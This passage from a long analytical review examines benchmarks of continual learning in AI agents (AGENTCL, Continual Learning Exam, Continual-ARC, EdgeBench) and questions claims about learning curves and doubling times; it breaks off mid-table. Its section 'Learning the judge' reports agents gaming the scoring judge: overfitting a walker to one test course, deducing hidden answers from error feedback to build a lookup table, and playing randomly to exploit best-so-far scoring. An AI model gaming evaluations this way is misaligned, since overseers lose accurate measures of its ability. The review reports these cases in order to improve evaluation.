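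Most of the sequences also have only tens of problems, which suits a method that keeps the full history. The ranking could well be different after a thousand problems, when that history would no longer fit in the context window.

The leaderboard doesn't show whether newer models learn better, because it still had the same twelve systems in November. But Snorkel AI, which hosts it, listed results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on several of its other benchmarks. Snorkel is also helping to measure how people perform on some of the tasks.

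### Controlling what later tasks can reuse

In the tests above, the problems within a task share a hidden structure, but the designers didn't control which earlier problems help with which later ones. *AGENTCL* (June 2026) controls this in sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Sequences built without this control barely distinguished good memory designs from poor ones.

Two memory designs are harder to tell apart when few tasks in the sequence have a useful earlier solution. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks on its own and 70% when it finds such a solution. Design A finds the solution in 80% of the cases where one exists, and design B in 40%. If every task has a useful earlier solution, A solves 64% of tasks and B solves 52%, a difference of 12 points. If only one task in ten has one, the difference shrinks to 1.2 points. With 200 tasks in each run, chance can easily produce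 a difference of 5 points, so an evaluator would probably conclude that the two designs are equally good.

*AGENTCL* also includes MemProbe, a method for finding out which parts of a memory design matter. It stores past interactions along with the insights and skills drawn from them, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. The gains from memory were often small, both on the ordinary sequences and on tasks outside any sequence.

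Planned sequences guarantee that earlier tasks help with later ones, so they can overstate how much memory would help a company whose jobs have little in common. To predict the benefit for that company, an evaluator would need to know how often its jobs repeat earlier work. Ordinary sequences may be closer to its situation, even though they are worse at ranking memory systems.

*ContinualSkillBench* links 100 subtasks in each of five domains and orders them by increasing difficulty and opportunity for reuse. Working through the subtasks in sequence generally improved performance, but the gain varied widely between models and domains. Because later subtasks are harder, an agent's raw scores could fall over the sequence even while it was learning.

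### Professional work in five levels

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) are much closer to ordinary office and engineering work. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It first lists the bug fixes in newer versions that affect the team's chip. At later levels it uses this list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review, and finally write up the defects for customers.

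The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of all levels with one submission per level. With feedback and a second submission, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of levels under the same conditions.

These figures don't measure learning, because the benchmark has no stateless control. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents carry from task to task would take a matched run with the harness reset before each task. Opus 5 may have passed 47.7% of levels because it learned a great deal, or because it was already good at this kind of work. A weak result is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that fails level 2 automatically fails the next three levels, whatever it could have learned there.

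The pass rates at successive levels don't settle the matter either. Opus 5 passed level 1 in 86% of tasks. Counting only the tasks in which it reached each later level, it passed level 2 in 66%, level 3 in 69%, level 4 in 85% and level 5 in 70%. The rise from level 2 to level 4 could be a sign of learning, but the tasks it was still working on by then were probably the easier ones. The checklists also get longer at later levels, which makes those levels harder to pass and could hide some learning.

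Even the matched run would measure only what agents carry from one task to another, such as from chip verification to accounting, which may be very little. To measure learning within a task, evaluators could use the benchmark's existing option to start an agent at a later level with the necessary files prepared. They could compare an agent that has worked through levels 1 to 3 with a fresh agent that starts at level 4 with the same files. Any difference would come from what the first agent remembered that wasn't in the files.

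Grading may also lower the scores. A submission passes only if another language model judges that it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the average level has 27 items. On a sample, the grader agreed with human judgements on 96.9% of items. If the disagreements were independent and equally likely on every item, a flawless submission would pass only about 43% of the time ($0.969^{27}$). The disagreements probably cluster on a few difficult items, so the real effect should be smaller.

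Chance also affects the scores. When DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw was allowed a second submission, its completion rate fell from 11.3% to 10.0%, but an extra chance to pass is unlikely to have reduced its ability. Differences of a point or two between systems therefore mean little. The gap between harnesses is much larger. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Without a control, though, there is no way to tell whether Hermes-Agent has better memory or just runs the tools better.

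### Puzzles that return after a gap

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes a test with a much tighter control. The test uses ARC, François Chollet's collection of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one colored grid turns into another. The puzzles require almost no specialist knowledge, so an agent can't get far by remembering facts from training.

The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid, and often returns only after about thirty other puzzles. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer and each extra example, with a limit of eight each. It loses the full 16 points if it doesn't solve the puzzle. An agent that remembers the rule can answer immediately without losing points, but a memorized answer is useless because the grid has changed.

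Let $U$ be the average share of this budget that the agent uses, and $U_0$ the share that the same agent uses with its memory wiped before every puzzle. The share learned is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*},$$

where $U^*$ is what an agent with perfect memory would use. That agent still pays for its first encounter with each rule, as it has nothing to remember yet. Suppose the wiped agent uses 40% of the budget on every puzzle. Perfect memory would reduce this to 5%, because only one puzzle in eight is a first encounter. An agent that uses 26% has then learned $(40-26)/(40-5)$, or 40%, of what it could. This is the same idea as normalized gain, but with a more realistic maximum.

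After the sequence, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's memory and test it on 100 new grids with familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar ones. For both tests, they report how much less the agent spends than the wiped agent, as a percentage. They run the tests four times with memory and four times without, so a baseline run that does well by chance distorts the results less than in *Continual Learning Bench*.

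The test also included a simple baseline program that stores every example the model has bought and shows it again for free when the rule returns. This program saved 37% on familiar rules with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 44% with GLM-5.3 Flash. The memory in an agent harness called prime-agent was less useful. With the harness's usual instructions, Qwen saved nothing and GLM saved 25% over three runs.

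GLM had written down the rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six stored notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle was coming. GLM received the necessary rule on only 40 of 154 returns. A recall test on the store would have found every rule, even though the agent had to buy examples again.

Other harnesses failed at different points. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, hermes-agent loaded its stored skills on every return, but they contained only general advice that didn't reduce spending. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. In prime-agent, a note survived the session only if the model marked it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did.

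Lenton and colleagues then tried better instructions. When they asked GPT-6 Luna to store anything that might help later, it saved 42% in prime-agent, but the improvement in the other two harnesses could have been due to chance. When they told it to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it, savings rose to between 62% and 72% in all three. With these instructions, GLM saved 74%. Qwen saved only 3% with them, and 34% when it was also given notes written by GLM.

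The harnesses could therefore store and reuse what the agents needed, but the agents relied on the detailed instructions to know what was worth storing. An agent in a new job may not have an expert available who already knows which notes will be useful.

None of the memory methods measurably helped with unfamiliar rules, even though these rules combine the same basic operations as the familiar ones. Further training of the weights did help. After Qwen learned to imitate GLM, it saved 29% on unfamiliar rules and solved about half of these puzzles, up from 18%. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since Qwen without this training solved 31% in a simpler set-up that had no tools. The method requires a stronger model as a teacher.

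The results come mostly from small models on the easiest of the three ARC editions, and more capable models may need less guidance. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining what it has stored, also failed to load during the runs, so its low score may understate what the harness can do when it works properly.

### Early gains and short histories

When agents do learn, much of the gain tends to come early. Sonnet's sales forecasts stopped improving after three rounds. In *Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026), agents with Claude Opus 5 solved two series of 20 related systems of equations. With memory, the cost per system fell rapidly at first and then stopped falling. This would be expected if each series contains only a few things worth knowing, such as a shortcut or the meaning of a column, because an agent that has found them has little left to learn from later problems.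 A forecast that extends the rate of improvement over the first five tasks to the next fifty would therefore be far too optimistic.

Across the tests, agents gained most when a later problem needed a specific fact, file or program from an earlier one and that item was back in the context. They gained little when they had to combine evidence from several studies or apply familiar operations in new combinations. Many of the gains were in efficiency. Agents needed fewer queries, fewer examples or, in the machine-learning tasks by Qin and colleagues, less time to reach a first solution.

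None of these tests lasts for months. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 poker hands. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the slowest agent spent 102 hours on the entire benchmark. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a test with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, but each of the first 30 days has only 10 to 15 questions, and the agent gets feedback after each question.

An agent that works for a company for half a year may get feedback weeks late or not at all. Its database may change ten times instead of once, and the people who knew why a rule existed may have left. Its notes will also pile up. *Continual-ARC* had only 25 rules to remember, yet a harness that showed six notes at a time missed the right one on three returns out of four.

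## Tests on one long task

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance Seed published in July 2026, measures how much agents improve within a single task, whereas the tests above looked at what agents carried from one problem to the next. ByteDance Seed claims that agents' average score rises along a simple mathematical curve, and calls this a scaling law. The term usually refers to formulas that predict how good a model will be from the amount of data and computation used to train it.

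### Half a day's work with a hidden judge

The 134 tasks fall into six families. The last column shows the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached after 12 hours.

| Family | Tasks | Example | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Reconstruct underground pollution from a few wells | 48.5 |
| Software engineering | 36 | Rewrite the program git in the language Zig | 67.4 |
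| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | Place the cells of a chip so that the wiring is short | 36.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | Produce documents for finance, law or health care | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Write a long proof that a computer can check | 55.0 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Play a game that takes people tens of hours to master | 39.3 |

These are big jobs. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57.2 hours per task and reaches 320 hours for the longest.

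In the git task, the agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like git. It can read git's original source code and run its own tests without limit. When it submits the program, a judge in a separate container runs tests the agent never sees and returns a score, a list of verdicts or a diagnosis. Limits on the number and frequency of submissions stop the agent from submitting every small change.

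The harness takes a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals and has the judge score it, without showing the agent the result. If the agent tries to finish early, the harness prompts it to continue. The reported score is the best one so far, so a failed experiment uses up time but doesn't lower the score.

Five models worked on every task for 12 hours, three times each, which comes to 24,120 hours. ByteDance Seed gives a total of about 38,000 hours, which presumably includes some longer runs. The average scores were:

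| Model | Harness | Context window (tokens) | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,000,000 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 256,000 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 256,000 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 200,000 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 200,000 | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.4's later scores are less reliable than the others, because its service failed more often after the sixth hour.

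### The learning curve

ByteDance Seed describes each model's average score with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{max}}{1 + (t_{mid}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the start and $S(t)$ is the average best score so far. $S_{max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and $t_{mid}$ is the time when it reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of points gained to points still missing from the ceiling is $(t/t_{mid})^\beta$, so each doubling of the time multiplies this ratio by $2^\beta$.

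Three scores are enough to calculate the three parameters. The curve that passes through Opus 4.8's averages at 2, 4 and 12 hours has $S_{max} \approx 54.3$, $t_{mid} \approx 0.83$ hours (50 minutes) and $\beta \approx 1.06$. This is arithmetic from the published averages, and ByteDance Seed's own fit uses many more measurements. The curve also comes close to the three scores that the calculation didn't use:

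| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Curve | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

After two hours, Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points and was 15.3 short of the ceiling, so the ratio of points scored to points remaining was 2.5. The ratio was 5.3 after four hours and 11 after eight. The agent therefore reaches half of the ceiling in the first 50 minutes but takes about six and a half hours to reach 90% of it.

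The estimated ceiling depends on which scores are used to fit the curve. Repeating the calculation with only the scores at 2, 4 and 6 hours gives a ceiling of 52.3, two points lower. ByteDance Seed also warns against reading $S_{max}$ as an absolute limit on what an agent can achieve.

The log-sigmoid closely fits the average scores of all five models over time. ByteDance Seed reports an average $R^2$ of 0.998, which means the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in those scores. The curve also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.993.

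In another test, ByteDance Seed fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict scores for the rest of the 12 hours. The typical error was less than one point. This is useful, but the scores had little room left to change. Assuming that Opus 4.8 would stay at its six-hour score would have given an error of only 3.2 points at the end.

### Why progress might follow this curve

ByteDance Seed offers a theory to explain the shape. The theory treats a task as many small units, each worth a few points. A unit might be a hidden test the program has to pass. Solving one unit can make others easier. For example, once the new version of git can read a repository, the agent can start testing commands that depend on reading one. In the theory, the chance of solving a unit is proportional to the total help it receives from units the agent has already solved.

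Let $x$ be the share of the attainable points that the agent has. If help spreads fairly evenly across the task, the rate of progress depends only on $x$, which is how much the agent can build on, and $1-x$, which is how much is left to do. Their product is 0.09 at 10% of the points, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%, so progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow at the end.

The theory then has to explain why this happens on a logarithmic time scale. ByteDance Seed assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching that the agent has to do. If the first level takes one hour and each further level takes three times as long, the agent finishes the first four levels after 1, 4, 13 and 40 hours. To move up one level, it always needs roughly three times as much total time as before. The level it has reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time, and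 the rate of progress becomes

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x).$$

The log-sigmoid curve solves this equation. ByteDance Seed proves that, under its assumptions, progress on a task with many small units follows the curve closely, while progress on a task with a few large units comes in jumps. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps.

These assumptions are hard to meet. Help doesn't spread evenly through a task with bottlenecks, and many real jobs have them. A compiler that can't yet read source code fails every test, however good its other parts are. The tasks also need similar midpoints and speeds. Otherwise, the average blends different curves and can still look like a smooth S without following the equation. ByteDance Seed acknowledges both problems and reports that the six families have visibly different average curves.

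The equation also can't explain how progress begins. If the agent has solved nothing, $x$ is 0, no unit receives any help and the rate of progress is 0. Some initial progress has to come from the model's existing knowledge, but the theory doesn't specify how much.

Finally, the theory assumes that a solved unit stays solved. An agent can ruin its own work, but a best-so-far score never falls, so it hides the damage. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs, also scores the state of the work at the end. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these runs were games or puzzles, in which a later move can destroy earlier progress. Such declines were the exception, and the average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. But they would matter to a company that receives the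 work as it stands when time runs out.

### How much the close fit proves

The $R^2$ of 0.998 is weaker evidence for a law than it seems, because the way EdgeBench measures progress makes a high value easy to reach. A best-so-far score can't fall, and averaging over 134 tasks with three runs each removes most of the noise. Almost any curve that rises and then levels off will fit such data well. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time, which never levels off, has an $R^2$ of 0.97 on Opus 4.8's six published averages.

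ByteDance Seed compared the log-sigmoid with four alternatives, using the runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours:

| Curve | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The data clearly favour a curve that levels off over a straight line. But the four S-curves differ by at most 0.014 points, which is far too little to choose between them. ByteDance Seed acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of its theory, so the close fit can't also count as evidence for that theory.

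On the logarithmic scale, progress should be fastest at 50% of the ceiling if the curve is a log-sigmoid, and at about 37% if it is a log-Gompertz. Opus 4.8 was already at 72% of its calculated ceiling after two hours, so telling the curves apart would require precise scores from the first hour.

An agent that learns nothing can produce a log-sigmoid too. Imagine one that makes a completely new attempt every 50 minutes and remembers none of the earlier ones. Each attempt gets a random score between 0 and 54.3, with every value equally likely. The expected best score after $k$ attempts is then

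$$54.3 \times \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{54.3}{1 + 1/k}.$$

Since $k$ is the elapsed time divided by 50 minutes, this is exactly a log-sigmoid curve with $t_{mid}$ = 50 minutes and $\beta = 1$. After ten hours and twelve attempts, the agent's expected best score is 50.1. Opus 4.8 scored 50.9 at that point, and its $\beta$ was about 1.06.

ByteDance Seed expects repeated attempts without learning to produce a different curve, the Weibull. That is correct if an attempt can only pass or fail. When attempts earn partial scores, the curve depends on how those scores are distributed, and a uniform distribution gives the log-sigmoid. Real agents don't draw their scores at random like this, but the example shows that distinguishing learning from repeated luck requires experiments beyond looking at the shape of the curve.

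#### Counting prior ability as learning

The formula sets the starting score at zero, so every point counts as something the agent learned during the run. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its first valid submission scored 42.8, and its best score after 12 hours was 67.0. GPT-5.5 had therefore earned almost two thirds of its final score before the judge gave any feedback on a valid solution.

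The averages don't show how common this is. A curve that starts at 20 points instead of zero fits Opus 4.8's six published scores almost equally well, missing none by more than 0.4 points. It has a ceiling of 53.5, a midpoint of 1.6 hours and a $\beta$ of 1.33. By this curve, the agent gained 31 points in 12 hours, whereas the original formula implies 51. The midpoint also doubles, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Reporting the first submission's score separately would resolve much of this uncertainty. In its comparison of successive models, covered in the next section, ByteDance Seed did choose tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same.

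#### Jumps and plateaus in single tasks

The gravitational-wave run also shows that the average curve reveals little about a single job. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. It spent the first few hours mostly on filtering and aligning the signals. Then the judge's feedback on the separate parts of the solution showed that the motion of the merging objects was the main weakness. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent worked on this part and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0. The part counted for 30% of the total score, so this improvement added 7.4 points, almost a third of the whole gain.

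This looks much more like learning than like a series of random attempts. The agent kept a working solution, found the weakest part and repaired it. But this is a single run that ByteDance Seed chose to describe, and the final solution was still weak on three of the five parts.

Long plateaus are also common in other tests. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks each, with 12 or 24 hours per task, to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without improvement. On one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for almost seven hours, long enough that stopping the run would have seemed reasonable, and then reached 8.58.

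Chance also has a large effect on scores. *AutoRSE* (2026) tested agents that improve recommendation systems, with three 12-hour runs per task. Most of the gains came in the first six hours, much as in EdgeBench, but runs of the same agent could level off at very different scores. The average curve may therefore predict the mean score of a hundred jobs quite well but be of little help in predicting the score of any one job.

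#### Learning the judge

In EdgeBench, the judge that gives feedback also decides the final score, so an agent can raise its score by learning about the judge instead of the problem. ByteDance Seed found several cases of this while developing the tasks. In one, an agent had to train a simulated two-legged walker, which the judge tested on a single fixed course. The agent's best walker scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 across 100 others. In another task, an agent worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions. It achieved a perfect score with a lookup table, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165 out of 1.

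Best-so-far scoring can reward luck in a similar way. An agent playing the game NetHack noticed that more random play gave it a better chance of one exceptional result. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501, but its average was 484.

ByteDance Seed revised or removed these tasks, limited submissions and made the feedback less specific, so such extreme cases shouldn't affect the published results, but it says these measures can't prevent every trick. A stronger safeguard would be a second set of hidden tests that evaluators use only for the final score, without giving the agent feedback. *MemoryBench* separates its training and test cases for the same reason.

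### One long run against six fresh starts

ByteDance Seed tested whether agents use their experience by giving Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks and comparing two ways of using the time. In the first, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, its history and the judge's feedback. In the second, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1.

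The two can also be compared at earlier times. After four hours, for example, the second method has had time for two attempts. ByteDance Seed took the better score in each of the 15 possible pairs from the six attempts and averaged those scores, so the result depends less on which attempts happened to come first.

The 6.9-point difference is the best evidence in EdgeBench that agents benefit from their experience, because both methods had the same time and the same chance of a lucky result. But six attempts without shared memory still reached 84% of the continuous run's score. Much of the learning curve's height therefore doesn't depend on experience from more than two hours earlier.

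The 6.9 points aren't an exact measure of learning, either. They leave out whatever the agent learns within each two-hour attempt, since both methods include it. They also include the benefit of keeping unfinished work, which isn't learning. An agent that needs five hours to write a working compiler can't finish it in any two-hour attempt, even if it knows exactly what to do, but the continuous agent can because it keeps its half-written program.

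Each fresh attempt also has to read the task and build a first working version again, which gives a continuing run a head start. Qin and colleagues found that a head start can account for most of the benefit of experience. In their tests on series of machine-learning problems, all five agents did better on average over the time limit when they kept their memory. When they compared equal numbers of solutions and ignored the time before the first valid one, memory gave a clear advantage only to Claude Sonnet. After they also subtracted the score of the first solution, memory gave no agent a clear advantage. It mainly helped the agents start sooner, and sometimes with a better solution. On the synthetic tasks, though, the gains in the search itself were larger for later tasks, which suggests that useful experience can build up. These agents carried memory between different problems, so the result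 may not apply to a long run on one task, but the same analysis would be worth doing on EdgeBench.

Evaluators could give a fresh agent the files from the first two hours, without notes or history, to separate the benefit of the work already done from the benefit of the knowledge gained. If the fresh agent then did as well as the continuous agent, the benefit would come mainly from the work.

Another experiment by ByteDance Seed comes fairly close to this. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 worked in a "Ralph loop", in which the harness starts a new session at least every two hours. Each new session has an empty context but keeps the files, the agent's progress report and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 in this loop and 42.6 in one continuous session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 in the loop and 26.1 in one session.

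Wiping the conversation therefore did no harm on average as long as the files and notes were kept. This suggests that most of the useful experience was in the folder, although the continuing session also lost detail whenever it compacted its context. Results differed widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 62.2 with the loop and 38.5 without it on a task to locate a source of groundwater pollution, but 41.7 with the loop and 62.5 without it on a web-server task. Each figure comes from at most three runs, so some of this variation is surely chance.

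The same experiment included a mode in which the agent sets itself a goal and keeps it active until it has checked that the task is complete. This mode raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8, but two of the 14 tasks accounted for most of the increase. GPT-5.5's average rose only from 42.6 to 43.1.

### A second restart experiment

No independent group appears to have repeated EdgeBench, although ByteDance Seed has released 51 of the tasks and the evaluation software. In the closest later test, part of *Infrathon*, Hu and colleagues compared one long run with two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on six tasks, two at each of three levels. Operator tasks involve a single computation, module tasks involve a component made of several parts, and system tasks involve a complete process for training a model or serving it to users.

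The long run won 9 of the 12 comparisons, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the level:

| Level | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|
| Operator | 102.6% |
| Module | 96.9% |
| System | 77.3% |

Four fresh starts did slightly better than one long run on operator tasks but much worse on system tasks, probably in part because the short runs ended before the work was finished. Across all the models in the main test, a typical run took 40.8% of its time to reach 90% of its final score on system tasks, and 24.6% on operator tasks. A short run has only 25% of the time.

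GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with fresh starts on both operator tasks and one module task. This is perhaps because Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes continues with an approach that a new attempt would have abandoned, but with so few tasks and runs, that is only a guess. The results still support ByteDance Seed's general finding that continuous work often beats restarts, but they also show that an average like 6.9 points can't be applied to a different mix of tasks.

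In 135 of the 150 *Infrathon* runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. Most of these gains were small, with a median of about 3% among runs that had a positive score at halfway, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. Many of the scores measure speed or compression and have no fixed maximum, so they can keep rising where a score out of 100 would level off.

### A larger context window

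If experience helps, an agent that can keep more of it in context should do better. ByteDance Seed tested this by running Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The agent with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both agents could save files and notes, but these didn't fully make up for the smaller window.

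Surprisingly, the gap was already there after two hours and then narrowed slightly. It should have grown as attempts accumulated if the main benefit were that the agent remembers more of them. One possible reason for the early gap is that a larger window lets the agent read more of the task material at once. Some of the software tasks contain over 100,000 lines of code, which a window of 200,000 tokens can't hold. This advantage would have little to do with learning from experience. Another possibility is that compaction in the first two hours removes details that the agent with the smaller window later has to work out again, so it starts behind and then partly catches up.

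The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators could compare results on tasks with small and large amounts of starting material, or record how often each agent compacts its context and what information it loses each time.

Opus 4.8 finished 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in the main test, but its context window was a million tokens, compared with 256,000 for GPT-5.5. On the 42 tasks, the larger window alone raised scores by more than 2.9 points, so GPT-5.5 might have come first if the windows had been equal.

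## Comparing successive models: the reported doubling times

ByteDance Seed bases its claim that learning speed doubles about every three months on a separate *EdgeBench* experiment with older and newer models.

### How ByteDance Seed reaches three months

*EdgeBench* compares the models on only 18 of its tasks, where their first attempts score about the same, so that prior knowledge doesn't count as learning. The average first score is 6.87 ± 0.97 points out of 100. Each model has three two-hour runs on each task, and its learning speed is the average number of points it adds to its first score. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026.

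ByteDance Seed plots learning speed against release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. It fits the line only to the leaders, meaning the two best models at each release date. If $G(d)$ is the gain that the line gives for date $d$, then

$$\log_2 G(d) = a + \frac{d}{T},$$

where $a$ is a constant and $T$ is the doubling time. The result therefore describes the most advanced models, as *EdgeBench* makes clear. A company that upgrades from one mid-range model to another may see a different rate.

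To support the claim, ByteDance Seed compares GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between them, which is three doublings, or about one every 74 days. Doubling every three months (91 days) would produce only about a 5.4-fold rise over the same period ($2^{221/91} \approx 5.4$).

Both numbers can be right, because the fitted line doesn't have to pass through either model. If GPT-5-Codex was 20% below the line and GPT-5.5 was 20% above it, a 5.4-fold rise along the line would be a rise of $5.4 \times 1.2/0.8$, or about 8-fold, between the two models. The runners-up at each date also affect the line's slope. Extending the trend for a year gives about 30-fold growth with a 74-day doubling time and 16-fold with a 91-day one.

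More frequent submissions alone can't explain why newer models gain more. ByteDance Seed found that newer GPT models submit more often, but that other model families don't show this pattern. It also found that later models turn a larger share of their submissions into new best scores.

They could still explain part of the eightfold rise, because both models in that comparison are GPT models. An agent that submits twice as often and succeeds with twice the share of its submissions sets four times as many new best scores. A higher share of successes also doesn't prove better learning, since a more skilled programmer makes more changes that work even without using the judge's feedback. In the 12-hour runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of successful submissions but finished 9 points behind GPT-5.5 and 12 behind Claude Opus 4.8.

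### How much the estimate depends on its design

The models span less than nine months, which is fewer than three doublings at the claimed rate. Over such a short period, steady exponential growth is hard to distinguish from one large jump. The three-month figure also comes from fitting one straight line to one selection of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, handled a similar problem more cautiously when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It selected models in four ways and fitted eight kinds of curve to each selection. One of the selections fills in the days between record-setting models with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases don't automatically look like faster progress.

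The choice of tasks is probably a larger source of error. ByteDance Seed gives a 95% confidence band for its line, but this kind of band reflects how far the models scatter around the line, so it doesn't show how the slope would change with a different set of 18 tasks.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose research experiments, does include this uncertainty. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, accounts for how much computation an agent needs to reach a result. The multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since a break in its trend. *TasteVal* recalculates that figure 1,000 times, each time with a new random sample of tasks and runs, and gets a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. In a year, the multiplier would grow about 130-fold at the short end of that interval and about 5-fold at the long end. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks,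 because the multiplier often differs tenfold or more between them. EdgeBench's doubling time is based on only 18 tasks, so its uncertainty could well be large too.

#### Small gains and a fixed maximum

A ratio is very sensitive to small errors when its denominator is small. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.5 gained 12 points in two hours. An eightfold rise would then mean that GPT-5-Codex gained 1.5 points. If its true gain was 1 point, the rise is twelvefold and the doubling time is 62 days, compared with sixfold and 85 days if it was 2 points. An error of half a point in the oldest model's gain therefore shifts the doubling time by about two weeks.

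The scale also leaves little room for further doublings. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. A gain of 12 points could double to 24 and then to 48, but not again to 96, so the trend would have to end within nine months, however good the models became. If the newest models already gain more than 12 points, small errors matter less, but the trend would have to end even sooner.

A slowdown on these 18 tasks would therefore be weak evidence that models had stopped getting better at learning. ByteDance Seed could switch to harder tasks, but it would also have to run the older models on them to compare the new results with the earlier trend.

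#### The first attempt

Models with similar first scores may still start with different abilities. An agent can choose when to submit, and a good strategy is to submit something simple early to find out what the judge rewards. ByteDance Seed observed that stronger agents build a version they can submit and then improve it with focused changes. If a newer model does this sooner, its first score may be low even though it could already do much better. The points it adds over the next hour would then count as learning, although much of the knowledge behind them came from training.

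Choosing tasks by their first scores can also exaggerate the gains. The selection will tend to include tasks on which a strong model started badly by chance. That model will probably do better on its next attempt even if it has learned nothing. ByteDance Seed could reduce this problem by using one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the gains.

#### Two hours by the clock

When the time limit is set in hours, any change that lets an agent do more work per hour can raise its score. If a provider generates text twice as fast, the agent can do in two hours what used to take four. On a log-sigmoid curve with $\beta = 1$ and a midpoint of eight hours, a model reaches a fifth of its ceiling after two hours and a third after four. Doubling the speed would therefore raise its two-hour score by 67%, with no change in how it learns. A limit on tokens or submissions would remove most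 of this effect, though users do benefit from a faster service.

The models also ran in different software. As in the main test, GPT models ran in Codex and all others in Claude Code. If the context windows also differed as they did in that test, that may explain part of any difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Two hours is also short for such large tasks. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reports that agents outperform people when the budget is small and fall behind when it is large, so a trend measured on a small budget may not hold on a large one. On the full benchmark, GLM-5.1 was 10.8 points behind GPT-5.5 after two hours, but over the next ten hours it gained 11.4 points and GPT-5.5 gained 11.6. GLM-5.1 may have had easier points left to gain, but learning measured from the second hour to the twelfth would be almost the same for both models.

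### Time to a given score

Another way to compare models is to measure how long each needs to reach the same score. This avoids dividing by a very small gain, and the result is easier to interpret because it shows how many hours the newer model saves. In EdgeBench's published averages for all 134 tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 36.5 points after six hours, while GPT-5.5 had 36.8 after two, so GPT-5.5 was roughly three times as fast.

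The ratio changes with the target score, however. In the table below, the times marked "about" are interpolated between the published scores.

| Target score | Slower model | Faster model | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
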